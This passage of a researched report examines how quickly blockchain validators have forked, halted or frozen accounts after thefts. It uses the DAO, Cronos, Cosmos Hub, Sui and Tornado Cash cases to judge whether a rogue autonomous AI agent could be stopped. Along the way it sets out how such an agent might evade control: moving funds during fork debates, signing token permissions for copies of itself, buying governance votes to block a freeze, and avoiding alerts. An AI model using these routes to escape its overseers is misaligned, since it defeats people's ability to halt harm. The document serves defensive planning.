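A flood of junk transactions works by using up the time a block producer has to choose transactions. Suppose a builder's computers can run 50 blocks' worth of transactions between one block and the next. An attacker would have to send more than 49 blocks' worth of junk each time to start crowding out paying customers. The builder could also ignore accounts that had sent junk before. Junk is still free to send, so an attacker with enough accounts might succeed, but a flood is no longer near-certain to stop a well-equipped builder from filtering, though it still adds expense.

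The objection is weaker still on today's Ethereum, where building blocks and validating them are separate jobs. Validators run every transaction in a block before they vote on it, so they could detect a forbidden call with little extra work. Only builders have to deal with the flood of junk transactions, because any they leave out of blocks never reach validators. A majority of validators could still reject any block that called the agent's contract.

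### The hard fork

Without the soft fork, Ethereum's users had to choose between a hard fork and doing nothing. A hard fork avoids the flooding problem because it moves the money once, at a chosen block, and leaves miners nothing to check afterwards. Hess, Keefer and Sirer estimated that investors would lose 30% to 100% of their investment if nobody acted. Sirer, who favoured the hard fork, also expected a contest with attackers that could last months. Alex Van de Sande, a lead designer at the Ethereum Foundation, had worked on both the soft fork and the friendly hackers' rescue to avoid a hard fork. He told IBTimes UK that he didn't want a world where "a very angry majority can arbitrarily take property from a group of people."

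*To fork or not to fork* (Wilcke, 2016), published on 15 July, explained how the fork would work. The developers had listed The DAO and all its child DAOs. At block 1,920,000, the new software would move all the ether in those contracts to a refund contract, where investors could exchange every 100 DAO tokens for one ether. Wilcke wrote that no single organisation could decide whether to fork, and that time was running short. An online poll called carbonvote, which weighted votes by the ether each voter held, would therefore decide whether Geth supported the fork by default.

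The result was 87% in favour. Futurism's *The Ethereum Hard Fork is Done* reported this as 87% of ether holders, but it was 87% of the ether whose owners voted, which doesn't measure turnout. The poll also wasn't binding, since anyone could change the setting or run other software. Miners mostly based their decisions on what other miners did. Members of one mining pool voted 65% against the fork, but the pool joined it because the other major pools had and because blocks mined on the losing side would probably earn nothing.

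The fork took place on 20 July. Buterin (2016) reported in *Hard Fork Completed* that about 85% of miners were on the new chain and that roughly 12 million ether had moved to the refund contract. This was more than three times the amount stolen because it included the ether the friendly hackers had rescued. Investors had already withdrawn about 4.5 million ether.

Some of the remaining miners and users kept the old chain running and named it Ethereum Classic. In their declaration of independence, they committed to the original ledger, free of interference by third parties. Blockworks' *The Ethereum ‘rollback’ idea was a joke* puts the dissenters at about 20% of the network. Everyone who had owned ether before the fork now owned the same amount on each chain. This was risky because anybody could copy a payment from one chain and repeat it on the other. In *Onward from the Hard Fork*, Buterin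 (2016) advised people who wanted to use their old-chain coins to move them to a separate account first. The thief kept the stolen ether on Ethereum Classic, where no refund had taken place.

### Where the month went

The soft fork took up the first 11 days, from the theft to the security alert. Another 17 days passed before Wilcke announced the final plan and the poll, and the hard fork followed five days later. Most of the time went into finding a remedy that worked and deciding whether to use it.

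The waiting period in The DAO's code also made delay fairly harmless. Lange noted in the alert that there was no urgency, because nobody could withdraw the money before mid-July. People took 33 days when they had about that long, and they might have moved faster under more pressure. The last five days are a better guide to how quickly a fork can happen once people agree on its terms, although by then the developers had been preparing for weeks. Ethereum was also only a year old, and far fewer businesses depended on it than today.

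### Reversals granted and refused

Sirer had predicted that undoing a mistake so early in Ethereum's life would set no precedent. The next big request to undo a mistake tested that prediction. In November 2017 a bug disabled a piece of shared code that many wallets from the company Parity Technologies relied on, making 513,000 ether impossible to spend. No one had stolen the ether, and a fork could have released it without taking anything from anyone. An Ethereum improvement proposal from 2018, *EIP-999*, was a plan to restore a repaired version of the code.

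Opponents objected to special treatment for people with a lot of money. One wrote in the discussion of *EIP-999* that they would be the first to maintain a version of Ethereum without the change if it went ahead. A coin vote followed, without the proposer's endorsement. Crowdfund Insider's *Ethereum Votes “No” to Rectifying Junior Developer Error* reported a result of 55% against, 39.4% in favour and 5.6% neutral, from 639 votes. *Ethereum. News. The Final Parity Vote Results Are In*, a post on the blogging site Steemit, put the turnout at nearly 4 million ether, or about 4% of all ether at the time. The average vote carried about 6,000 ether, so a few rich holders could have changed the result. Parity then announced that it had no intention of splitting Ethereum over the money, according to Brave New Coin's *Parity Tech has ‘no intention of splitting Ethereum’ over 513,000 stranded ETH*.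 The threat of a second Ethereum Classic probably mattered at least as much as the poll.

On 21 February 2025 thieves took more than $1.4 billion from the exchange Bybit, including 401,347 ether. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers altered what Bybit's staff saw on their screens, so the staff approved the transfer themselves. Arthur Hayes, a former head of the exchange BitMEX, publicly asked Buterin whether he would support rolling back the chain. Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, said in an online discussion that the community should perhaps vote on it, according to DL News.

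No fork followed the Bybit theft. Blockworks argues that nobody serious wanted one, and points out that a rollback would have been a much bigger intervention than the DAO fork. The DAO fork changed only the balances of listed contracts, whereas a rollback returns the whole ledger to an earlier point and cancels every later transaction. A narrower fork would have had to target the stolen ether wherever the thieves moved it, and some of it would soon have reached people who had accepted it in good faith.

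Gnosis Chain, a smaller network that follows Ethereum's design, did grant a reversal later that year. An attacker began draining the trading protocol Balancer on 3 November, according to Bloomberg's *Hack Drains Over $100 Million From Crypto Protocol Balancer* (2025). About $9.4 million of the stolen money was on Gnosis Chain, whose validators approved a soft fork that froze it. On 12 December Philippe Schommers, the head of infrastructure at the company behind the network, asked validators to install a hard fork that would return the money. The hard fork took effect on 22 December with the support of a majority of validators, according to DL News' *Gnosis Chain forks to recover $9m lost in Balancer hack*. Elem and Talmon give the duration as about 30 days, but by these dates the hard fork took effect 49 days after the theft began and 10 days after Schommers' request.

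Gnosis Chain has no formal vote on rule changes. *Who can govern Gnosis Chain*, a post on its forum, lists the groups that would all have to agree for a hard fork to avoid a split, including validators, software teams and anyone with a balance. Schommers warned that nodes which didn't follow the majority would incur penalties, according to The Defiant's *Gnosis Hard Fork to Recover Balancer Funds Sparks Debate on Immutability*. Coinspeaker's *Gnosis Chain Warns of Validator Penalty Post Balancer Hack Recovery Hard Fork* (2025) reported that the network repeated the warning to the remaining validators the day after the fork. Miners who stayed with Ethereum Classic in 2016 faced no such penalties because they had no stake on the new chain.

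| Case | At stake | Where the money was | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The DAO, 2016 | 3.6 million ether stolen | Locked by the fund's own code | Hard fork after 33 days |
| Parity, 2017–18 | 513,000 ether | Stuck in disabled wallets | Refused after a coin vote |
| Bybit, 2025 | 401,347 ether and other assets | In accounts the thieves controlled | No fork |
| Gnosis Chain, 2025 | $9.4 million | Frozen by a soft fork | Hard fork after 49 days |

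In both successful cases, the money could not move while people argued. This seems close to a necessary condition for a fork that edits balances, but the Parity case shows that it isn't sufficient. The loss also has to matter to enough of the network. The DAO had raised about 15% of the value of all ether, judging by Sirer's figures for the fall in price. The Parity wallets held only about 0.5% of all ether, and the share stolen from Bybit was smaller still. The $9.4 million on Gnosis Chain equaled about 7% of the $138 million that users had deposited in the chain's financial applications. Four cases cannot establish a rule, and Ethereum's users had also seen the chain split once by the time Parity asked for help.

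Elem and Talmon report an average success rate of 87.8% for interventions decided by a community, including the DAO and Gnosis forks. Their five cases are all interventions that went ahead and don't include the Parity or Bybit refusals, so the rate is weak evidence of whether a community would agree to act.

### What a fork could do to an agent

A hard fork could take an agent's balance on one chain or replace the code of its contracts there. But the debate over the fork would be public and would probably last for weeks, giving the agent plenty of time to move its money. The DAO thief could not do this because the fund's code imposed a waiting period. An agent has little reason to keep its savings under such a restriction unless it earns something by doing so, for example by staking. A fork could still disable the agent's contracts, which cannot move, but the agent could publish copies and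 ask its customers to use those.

The sequence used on Gnosis Chain, a quick freeze followed by a slow decision about the money, would work better against an agent. But validators would have to freeze the account before the agent emptied it, and the agent might have other accounts that they had not found.

The DAO was also an easier target than an autonomous agent would be, because its code and money were both on Ethereum, in the ledger that the fork changed. A fork does not affect the ordinary computers that hold an agent's model and memory, or its savings on other chains. If a minority kept running the old chain, as in 2016, the agent could also sell the balance it still held there.

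## How quickly have networks halted or frozen accounts in an emergency?

Networks that managed to halt or freeze accounts have mostly done so between half an hour and a few hours after the first alarm, but the alarm has sometimes come days or weeks after the harm. Gnosis Chain's validators froze the stolen money first and decided later what to do with it. Against an agent, the freeze would matter most, because a freeze or a halt achieves little once the money has left the chain.

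### Half an hour, counted from the alarm

Elem and Talmon collected 705 incidents from 2016 to 2026 in which people lost money on or around blockchains. They set aside 104 in which no emergency power could have helped, such as frauds by a project's own founders and the collapse of whole currencies, leaving 601 technical attacks. Somebody used an emergency power in 130 of these (22%). These tended to be the larger thefts, and together they involved $7.5 billion of the $9.6 billion at stake.

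In 52 cases, they could verify who acted, when, and with what result.

| Who held the power | Cases | Typical time to contain the harm | Average success | Value protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed group of keyholders | 38 | About 30 minutes | 38.0% | $0.55 billion |
| A council with delegated powers | 9 | 60–90 minutes | 54.4% | $0.88 billion |
| A vote or the wider community | 5 | Days to weeks | 87.8% | $0.17 billion |

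The success rates don't show that votes work best, because there were only five votes, and in at least three (the DAO and Gnosis Chain forks and a vote on the Sui network) the money was already locked before the community decided. Elem and Talmon score the Sui vote at 73%, almost exactly the share of the stolen money that validators had frozen beforehand ($162 million of $220 million). The vote settled what would happen to that money but didn't stop any more from leaving. Keyholders score lower because they often have to act while money is still leaving. Elem and Talmon likewise describe the votes' success as closer to legitimacy and full recovery than to immediate containment.

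The categories also don't separate node operators from other actors. Elem and Talmon put a halt by BNB Chain's validators in the keyholder group, along with token issuers who can freeze their own tokens, but classed the Sui validators' freeze as the work of a delegated body. When they sorted the cases by breadth instead, actions against single accounts or functions took a median of 90 minutes, and actions against whole applications or networks took a median of 114. The 114 minutes is probably a better guide to how long a halt would take than the 30 minutes for keyholders.

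Response times vary widely from case to case. The emergency council of Arbitrum, a network built on top of Ethereum, froze 30,766 ether two days after a theft on 18 April 2026, according to The Defiant's *Arbitrum Freezes 30,766 ETH Linked to KelpDAO Exploit*. The attackers responded by moving another $1.5 million from Ethereum to Bitcoin.

These times all start at the first credible alert, so they exclude the period before anyone noticed the harm. The theft of $625 million from the Ronin bridge in March 2022 went undetected for six days. In *Cosmos hub halts for 24 hours after Neutron governance attack*, Toon (2026) mentions that the exchange Osmosis took 74 days to discover that somebody had created 40 unbacked bitcoin tokens. An agent that quietly paid its bills might never trigger an alert.

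Even an immediate alarm would often come too late to prevent the theft itself. In *SoK*, Zhou, Xiong and colleagues (2022) studied 181 incidents on Ethereum and BNB Chain over four years and found that 56% of the attacks took more than one transaction, which left defenders some time to step in. The rest took only one. A halt can still help after such an attack, because taking the money and moving it off the chain are separate steps. The attacker on Cronos took the money in one transaction but was still moving it off the chain when the chain stopped.

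### Cronos: 103 minutes

Cronos is a blockchain launched by the exchange Crypto.com. Its largest lending service, Tectonic, let people borrow other users' deposits if they put up collateral. On 30 August 2026 an attacker raised the price of a thinly traded token almost 300-fold, then used the token as collateral to borrow everything Tectonic had. Bitquery's *The $120 million Tectonic hack that shut down Cronos* (2026) reconstructs most of the timeline from the ledger. The Block's *Cronos says $9.2 million remains unrecovered after Tectonic exploit, chain rollback* (2026) reports the time of detection from Cronos's post-mortem.

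| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:38:56 | The attacker starts to build up the collateral |
| 12:49:39 | One transaction takes $120.4 million from nine lending pools |
| 12:52:54 | The attacker starts sending money to Ethereum |
| About 13:25 | The Cronos team identifies the attack |
| 14:31:24 | The last batch of money leaves |
| 14:32:47 | The chain stops |
| 23:49:01 | The chain restarts from a point just before the attack |

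The team noticed after 36 minutes, and the validators stopped the chain about 67 minutes later. By then, $8.3 million had left the chain by Bitquery's count, or $9.19 million by Cronos's. By either count, more than 92% of the money remained on it.

This was in large part because the attacker moved the money out slowly. The attacker had to sell several kinds of tokens and then send the proceeds in 28 batches through a bridge, a service that takes payment on one chain and pays out the equivalent on another. About $60 million never reached the bridge because the attacker had put it into a trading pool on Cronos. A person was apparently making the transactions by hand, since one failed and the attacker adjusted it and tried again. An agent could do the same work with fewer pauses. It could also prepare as patiently as this attacker, who had set up a contract twelve days earlier and rehearsed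 with about $1,900 of each of five tokens without anyone raising the alarm.

After the chain stopped, the attacker still held about $111 million on it. The validators therefore agreed to roll Cronos back, which nobody seriously tried on Ethereum after the Bybit theft. They discarded 10,961 blocks, erasing 1 hour and 54 minutes of everyone's transactions. The rollback even returned $5 million that the attacker had put up as genuine collateral. It could not recover the attacker's ether on Ethereum, and by 3 September the attacker had put almost 3,259 ether into Tornado Cash.

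Few other networks could act this quickly. Web3 is Going Just Great's *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft* reports that Cronos has relatively few validators and that Crypto.com controls many of them. The same page says the chain was offline for almost 24 hours, but blocks resumed after a little over nine. The longer figure may include the time services took to recover. The next day, Cronos Network (2026) told node operators to restart from a fresh copy of the ledger and warned that some bridges and applications would need more time.

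### Buying a vote for $20,199

A chain can also halt to trap money stolen elsewhere. The Cosmos Hub did so in September 2026, after an attack on Neutron, a smaller Cosmos chain that had gone into maintenance mode in June. Holders of Neutron's NTRN token could vote on changes, including who controlled some of the applications. Somebody submitted a proposal titled "AI Agent Takeover" and spent $20,199 on NTRN. According to Whale Alert's *Cosmos Hub resumes after 24-hour outage following attacker stake* (2026), the buyer staked the tokens 12 minutes before voting closed, which left opponents little time to respond.

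The proposal passed and gave the attacker control of two applications, Astroport and Drop, which held about $9.5 million. Neither Toon nor White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack* attributes the attack to an AI agent, but an agent with modest savings could have carried it out. Where votes are this cheap, an agent could also buy enough of them to defeat a proposal to freeze its own account.

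Neutron stopped first, which trapped an estimated $5 million. But the attacker had already sent a large amount of ATOM, the Cosmos Hub's currency, to an account on the Hub. The Hub's software had no fault, but its validators decided to halt the whole chain anyway, trapping 1.2 million ATOM worth over $2.2 million. Toon reports that $1.8 million had by then reached Ethereum. Another $300,000 was stuck in THORChain, a service for exchanging coins between chains, and was due to go back to the Hub.

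The Hub produced no blocks for 24 hours and 48 minutes. It resumed at 12:00 UTC on 23 September, so it must have stopped at about 11:12 the day before. During the pause, the validators arranged to move the attacker's ATOM to an account that several validator companies control jointly. (Whale Alert puts the amount at 1.23 million ATOM and White at 1.73 million.)

The attacker presumably didn't sign this transfer, so the nodes must have accepted a change to the ledger that the ordinary rules forbid. In effect, the Hub carried out a small hard fork in about a day, whereas the DAO fork took 33 days and the Gnosis fork 49. The halt kept the money from moving while the validators settled the matter. They were also few enough to talk to one another. By Halataei's count two months later, the owners of 16 keys held the two thirds of the stake needed to restart the chain.

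The halt also prevented everyone else who used the Hub from making transactions for a day. An agent's savings would often be much smaller than $2.2 million, so validators might be less willing to stop a whole chain over them.

### A halt before any harm

On 30 November 2026, the Cosmos Hub halted again, this time to prevent an attack. Cosmos Labs, the company that develops its software, had found a critical flaw that nobody had yet exploited. It asked every validator to stop. One of them, Figment, posted a notice that Pingoru's *Cosmos Hub validator paused during network-wide emergency chain halt* (2026) reproduces. It gives the order of events:

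1. The Hub halts at an agreed block. Figment dates the start of its own stoppage to 23:06 UTC.
2. Cosmos Labs waits until validators with at least 67% of the voting power have stopped.
3. It publishes the repaired software and announces a restart time.
4. The validators install the software and restart together eight hours later.

Cosmos Labs waited until validators with 67% of the stake had switched off before publishing the repair, although a third is enough to stop the Hub. A published repair shows attackers where the flaw is. With only a third of the stake offline, a few validators returning too early with the old software could have restarted the chain while it was still vulnerable. Waiting for two thirds left a wide margin against that risk. It also let Cosmos Labs know that enough validators were paying attention to restart the chain, which requires roughly the same share.

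CoinLab's *Cosmos Hub validators halt chain to patch a vulnerability* (2026) gives the planned restart time as 11:00 UTC on 1 December. Cosmos Labs would have had its 67% eight hours earlier, by about 03:00, four hours after the halt began. The plan therefore meant an outage of nearly twelve hours. Pingoru's *Cosmos Hub (ATOM) Network Halt* (2026) reports that BitGo, which stores cryptocurrency for clients, warned that ATOM deposits and withdrawals might be late.

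In June 2024, a faulty upgrade stopped the Cosmos Hub for about four hours, and restarting also took longer than finding a repair. Developers fixed the fault quickly, but the chain had to wait while only 55% of validators had installed the new version, according to CryptoSlate's *Major v17 update causes 4-hour Cosmos Hub downtime, ATOM token stable*.

In November, validators stopped at the request of one company, before they had the repaired software. Validators appear to do this habitually. On 9 November, Figment had also paused its validators on another network, Injective, at the request of the foundation behind it. Cosmos Labs could presumably send a similar request about an agent through channels that already exist. Validators would have less reason to comply, though, because a flaw in the Hub's software threatens their own stake, while an agent that defrauds people on the internet may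 not damage the Hub at all.

### The next chain along

The Hub's repair reached validators in time, but an earlier one from Cosmos Labs didn't. In May 2026 the company fixed a flaw in a software module that several chains shared. It believed no running chain was affected and gave no public warning, according to The Block's *Cosmos Labs says it wrongly cleared the bug* (2026). In August, attackers used the flaw against six chains.

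The first target was a chain called MANTRA. Two days later, on 22 August, an attack hit the chain TAC, and hours later another hit KiiChain, where the attacker repeated one sequence of steps against 18 accounts. KiiChain's team noticed the withdrawals itself and halted the network at 22:50:58 UTC. Rekt's *Kiichain* reports that 54.4% of the stolen tokens remained on the chain. The attacker had moved most of the rest to BNB Chain and sold them there. Whale Alert's *Cosmos EVM security incident prompts multiple chains to halt* (2026) reports that Cosmos Labs advised the chains it contacted to ask their validators to stop, and that MANTRA restarted after about 30 hours.

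Each halt protected a single chain. KiiChain's validators could have halted their chain two days earlier, or installed a fix, if they had known that the attack on MANTRA would work against them too. Operators facing an agent would have the same difficulty, since one network's validators might know about it long before another's. Copies of the agent could also work on several chains at the same time.

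### Freezing an account while the chain runs

Validators who know which accounts to block can block them without stopping everyone else. The exchange Bybit examined 166 blockchains and found working functions for freezing funds on 16. Another 19 could add them with fairly small changes. After a thief took about $570 million from a bridge on BNB Chain in October 2022, the validators coordinated a halt, and the network blocked the thief's accounts through a list fixed in its configuration. Sui's list of blocked accounts is easier to change, because validators can edit it while their software is running.

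Sui's validators used that list in May 2025. On 22 May a thief took about $223 million from Cetus, an exchange on Sui, according to Digital Money Box's *Blockchain security firm releases Cetus hack post-mortem report*. Elem and Talmon describe how the response went on from there:

1. Validators refused to process any transaction from two accounts that belonged to the thief. This froze about $162 million. Like a Cosmos-type chain, Sui needs the approval of more than two thirds of the stake, so validators with a little over a third can keep an account frozen.
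2. Cetus asked for a vote on a change to the protocol that would recover the money.
3. The Sui Foundation, which supports the network, abstained in order to stay neutral. Validators and other stakers with 90.9% of the stake voted in favour.
4. The upgrade moved the money to an account with six keys, any four of which could release it. Cetus, the foundation and the security firm OtterSec shared the keys.

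The first step, the freeze, stopped the thief from spending the frozen money and required no new software. The later steps took the money away from the thief, which a freeze alone cannot do. About $60 million had left before the freeze.

A freeze can also fail because it blocks only some of the ways to move money out of an account. In November 2025 Sonic, another blockchain, froze an attacker's accounts within two hours of the theft from Balancer. The accounts could no longer send transactions, but the attacker still got 78.5% of the money out. Some tokens let their owner sign a permission that a second account can submit to collect them, so the owner doesn't have to send a transaction. The attacker signed such permissions for an account that Sonic had not frozen. An agent could sign permissions like these long before anyone suspected it and leave them with a copy of itself. Sonic's freeze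 would have worked better if it had stopped tokens from leaving the accounts by any route.

A network can also combine the two methods. In December 2025, the validators of the Flow blockchain stopped the whole network after an attacker created counterfeit tokens and extracted about $3.9 million. The recovery then restricted only 1,060 accounts, fewer than one in 10,000, and left honest users' transactions in place. This approach gives operators time to look for an attacker's other accounts, but it briefly stops the network for everyone. It would suit stopping an agent with many wallets if they were all on one chain and somebody could link them.

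| Case | What validators did | Taken | Escaped | Cost to other users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sui, May 2025 | Froze two accounts | $223 million | About $60 million | Little: the chain kept running |
| KiiChain, August 2026 | Halted the chain | 148 million KII tokens | 45.6% of them | No transactions during the halt |
| Cronos, August 2026 | Halted after 103 minutes, then rolled back | $120.4 million | $8.3–9.2 million | 9 hours offline; 1 hour 54 minutes of transactions erased |
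| Neutron and Cosmos Hub, September 2026 | Halted both chains | $9.5 million | $1.8 million | Almost 25 hours offline on the Hub |
| Cosmos Hub, November 2026 | Halted before an attack | Nothing | Nothing | A planned outage of nearly 12 hours |

The freeze on Sui disrupted bystanders far less than any of the halts did, although the thief got away with a larger share of the money than on Cronos. That difference may have more to do with how fast each thief moved than with whether validators froze accounts or halted the chain. All the thefts moved large amounts of other people's money on a public ledger, which made a quick response easier. Validators could see what had happened and hardly needed to debate whether it was wrong. But a harmful agent's payments might look like anyone else's, and evidence of the harm might lie entirely outside the chain.

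### What each minute costs

Elem and Talmon offer a formula for deciding who should hold an emergency power. In simplified notation, the expected cost of an arrangement is

C + Σ p(h) × (T × D(h) + B).

The sum runs over every kind of emergency h, where p(h) is the chance of that emergency and D(h) is the damage it does per minute. T is the number of minutes the arrangement needs to contain it. B is the disruption to bystanders when somebody uses the power. C is the harm from having the power at all, even if nobody uses it, because people may trust a network less if someone can interfere with it.

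Suppose, purely as an illustration, that an agent has found a way to drain $80,000 a minute from other people's accounts. This is about the average rate at which money left Cronos between the theft and the halt. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of this happening in a given year and that any response costs bystanders $1 million. Leaving C aside for the moment, the results are:

| Who decides | Time to stop the agent | Amount drained | Expected cost per year, without C |
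|---|---|---|---|
| Keyholders | 30 minutes | $2.4 million | $0.34 million |
| A council | 90 minutes | $7.2 million | $0.82 million |
| A vote | 3 days | $345.6 million | $34.66 million |

In the first row, 10% of the sum of $2.4 million and $1 million is $340,000. The last row assumes that there is enough money to take, but Tectonic held about $122 million, which would have run out after about 25 hours at this rate. With that limit, the vote's expected cost falls to $12.3 million, which is still 15 times the council's, so a vote is too slow for this kind of agent.

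The choice between keyholders and a council is much less clear, because they differ by only $480,000 a year. Elem and Talmon calculate C by multiplying the network's market value by a discount for lost trust, then adjusting for public opinion. They estimated opinion by using software to score how positive or negative the wording of 271 online posts was, and the average was almost exactly neutral. For a network worth $1 billion, an extra discount of 0.05% would cost $500,000 and cancel out the keyholders' advantage, and nobody can measure lost trust that precisely. Elem and Talmon accept that C and B are more useful as aids to thinking than as quantities to estimate with confidence.

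Their treatment of B also seems to understate the harm of long halts. They count the disruption once, however long it lasts, because a three-hour pause is not, in their view, three times as disruptive as a one-hour pause. But someone who needed to repay a loan on the Cosmos Hub was surely worse off after 25 hours than after one. If B grew with the length of the halt, a narrow freeze would look better than a halt whenever the restart was likely to be slow.

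The example also leaves out the time operators would take to notice the agent. The Cronos team took 36 minutes to notice the attack. With the same delay, the agent would drain another $2.9 million, more than it could take during the keyholders' whole response. Faster detection could therefore save more money than giving a smaller group the power to stop the agent.

The result would reverse for a slower agent. An agent that did $10 of damage a minute would cost its victims $43,200 during a three-day vote, far less than the assumed $1 million cost of an intervention. Validators could then deliberate before freezing its account, as long as the agent didn't read the proposal and move its money while they were voting.

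## Did validators obey the sanctions on Tornado Cash, and did that stop it?

A theft is usually over within hours, but a harmful agent could operate for years, and operators would have to block it the whole time. Ethereum's operators faced a similar task in August 2022, when the United States imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash, a service that nobody could switch off. Some operators left its transactions out of their blocks, which delayed them by seconds. Use of the service fell by about 90%, but mostly for other reasons.

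### A program without a switch

Tornado Cash is a mixer, a service that hides which account a payment came from. Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone (2025), in *The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools*, describe how it works. Someone who wants to move one ether privately takes four steps:

1. The user's computer generates a secret number and computes its hash.
2. The user sends one ether and the hash to a smart contract, which adds the hash to a record of all deposits.
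3. Later, the user sends the contract a zero-knowledge proof. This shows that the user knows the secret behind one of the unspent deposits without revealing which one.
4. The contract checks the proof and pays one ether to any account the user names.

Each contract accepts only one deposit size (0.1, 1, 10 or 100 ether), so observers can't use the amount to match a withdrawal to a deposit. Each user hides among the other depositors and is better protected when there are more of them.

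The contracts that hold Tornado Cash deposits have no administrator's key, so nobody can pause them, change them or take out someone else's money. This makes Tornado Cash the closest precedent for an agent that keeps running after its makers are gone. It is harder to switch off than an agent because it needs no server or income of its own. But it can't plan or move, and operators who want to block it always know its addresses.

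### Was it illegal to include its transactions?

On 8 August 2022, the US Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) added Tornado Cash to its sanctions list. The Treasury alleged that the service had laundered more than $7 billion since 2019. By the time Wahrstätter and colleagues did their study, 90 of the 132 Ethereum addresses on the list belonged to Tornado Cash. OFAC had never listed a smart contract's address before. It later explained that the sanctions applied to the contracts that the Tornado Cash organisation had put on the blockchain, not to the open-source code.

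Six users sued over the sanctions, and in November 2024 the Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The law behind the sanctions lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court reasoned that property must be ownable, and that nobody can own a smart contract that nobody can change or keep others from using. The ruling covered only such immutable contracts.

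The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list on 21 March 2025. The following month, a district court in Texas declared the original decision unlawful and barred the Treasury from enforcing it. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted Roman Storm, one of Tornado Cash's makers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and evading sanctions.

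The court's reasoning would also protect an agent's immutable contracts, but not contracts that somebody can still change. It is less clear how sanctions would apply to the agent's money. The money is property, but the law covers property only if a foreign person has an interest in it, and a self-sovereign agent might have no such person behind it.

None of this settled what validators had to do while the sanctions were in force. US law forbade anyone under its jurisdiction to deal in a sanctioned party's property or provide it with services. Wahrstätter and colleagues report a debate over whether this required validators, builders or relays to leave out strangers' transactions that involved a sanctioned party. If they had no such duty, firms that filtered transactions by OFAC's list were doing more than the law required. If they had one, filtering by the list might not have been enough,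 because the sanctions also cover accounts that a sanctioned party uses but OFAC has not listed.

Large validators gave different answers about how they would respond to the sanctions. The Block's *Ethereum is grappling with the risk of censorship after The Merge* (2022) reports that Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, said he would rather close the company's staking service than filter transactions. Kraken said it was monitoring the discussion. Bitcoin Suisse, a Swiss staking provider, replied that the questions were complex and had no clear answers yet.

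The Fifth Circuit's decision concerned what OFAC may put on the list, so it did not resolve this either. Validators would face the same uncertainty if OFAC listed an account belonging to an agent's owner.

### One miner, then one relay

Wahrstätter and colleagues collected 273,403 deposits and withdrawals from Tornado Cash's main contracts on Ethereum, covering January 2021 to mid-November 2022. They then checked who had made the blocks that contained them.

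For the first 38 days of the sanctions, Ethereum still relied on miners. Ethermine, a mining pool with 22% of the network's computing power, had been making about 203 blocks a day that contained Tornado Cash transactions. After the sanctions it made about 21, a fall of almost 90%. The other large miners' totals fell by 50% to 65% because there were fewer such transactions to include. A fall of that size would have left Ethermine making 71 to 102 of these blocks a day, so it was leaving out roughly three quarters of what it would otherwise have included. No large miner stopped including the transactions entirely.

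On 15 September 2022 Ethereum replaced its miners with validators, and many validators began buying blocks instead of building their own. *Ethereum's Proposer-Builder Separation* (Heimbach, Ferreira Torres and colleagues, 2023) describes how a builder sends its finished block to a relay with an offer of payment. The relay shows the validator only a short summary of the block, called a header. The validator signs the header of the most profitable block before the relay hands over the contents.

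The validator therefore commits to a block without knowing what is in it or what the builder left out. It can control filtering only by choosing which relays to connect to, which it lists in a settings file, or by building the block itself.

This arrangement gave Flashbots a great deal of influence. The company maintains the software that most validators use for the trade, and it also ran a relay that forwarded no blocks with Tornado Cash deposits or withdrawals. In the two months after the change, outside builders made 57.7% of Ethereum's blocks, and the Flashbots relay carried 79% of the blocks that passed through relays. Multiplying the two gives the 46% of blocks that Wahrstätter and colleagues attribute to filtering firms. They call this a minimum because a few smaller relays and validators filtered too.

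The 46% is the share of blocks that were closed to Tornado Cash transactions. Most blocks would have contained none anyway, since there were only 1,630 deposits and withdrawals in October for roughly 223,000 blocks. The figure also doesn't measure how many validators chose to obey the sanctions. Most of the validators behind the closed blocks had probably just connected to the most popular relay and accepted the best offer.

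Two of the ten largest validators included no Tornado Cash deposits or withdrawals. Figment got 96.8% of its 8,400 blocks from outside builders, through relays that filtered out these transactions. Bitcoin Suisse built almost all of its 9,271 blocks itself. At October's rate, about 60 of those blocks should have contained a Tornado Cash transaction, so chance can't explain the absence. Bitcoin Suisse was evidently filtering, despite its non-committal statement in September. Coinbase included some of the transactions.

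Validators could have gone further and refused to vote for others' blocks that contained Tornado Cash transactions. If a majority had done so, the transactions would have been kept out permanently. In a call with developers ten days after the sanctions began, Buterin said this was unlikely. Companies The Block identified managed nearly 40% of all staked ether, and Lido's operators held more than 30%. The two groups overlapped somewhat, but together they might have been able to form a majority.

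The transactions kept getting through, which shows that no such majority formed. Validators who joined one would have taken a serious risk, because according to The Block, developers were discussing how to destroy the stake of those who filtered, and Buterin supported punishing them. Builders and relays need no stake, so the firms that did most of the filtering had none to lose in those roles.

### A filter with holes

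Heimbach and colleagues followed all eleven relays known at the time until the end of March 2023. They counted a transaction as sanctioned if it moved ether or any of several major tokens to or from a listed address. Sanctioned transactions were twice as likely to appear in blocks that validators built without relays as in relayed blocks. This is roughly the ratio that would result if half of the relayed blocks excluded sanctioned transactions completely and the other half treated them like any others.

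The relays that promised to filter did not do so reliably. Heimbach and colleagues found "significant gaps" in their filtering. In *SoK: MEV Countermeasures*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues also found public evidence on the ledger that services claiming to comply with the sanctions were not strictly doing so.

The studies counted different things, so this result does not necessarily conflict with the finding that Flashbots' relay never forwarded a Tornado Cash transaction. Wahrstätter and colleagues looked for deposits to and withdrawals from Tornado Cash's main contracts, which are easy to recognise. Heimbach and colleagues searched every step of every transaction for payments involving any of 134 listed addresses. A relay could catch all the direct deposits and still miss money that reached a listed address through other contracts.

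### How long did the transactions wait?

Wahrstätter and colleagues also measured the delay. They modified the software on an Ethereum node in Europe to record when each transaction first arrived, and logged 316.5 million transactions between April and November 2022. They calculated each transaction's waiting time by subtracting its arrival time from the timestamp of the block that included it.

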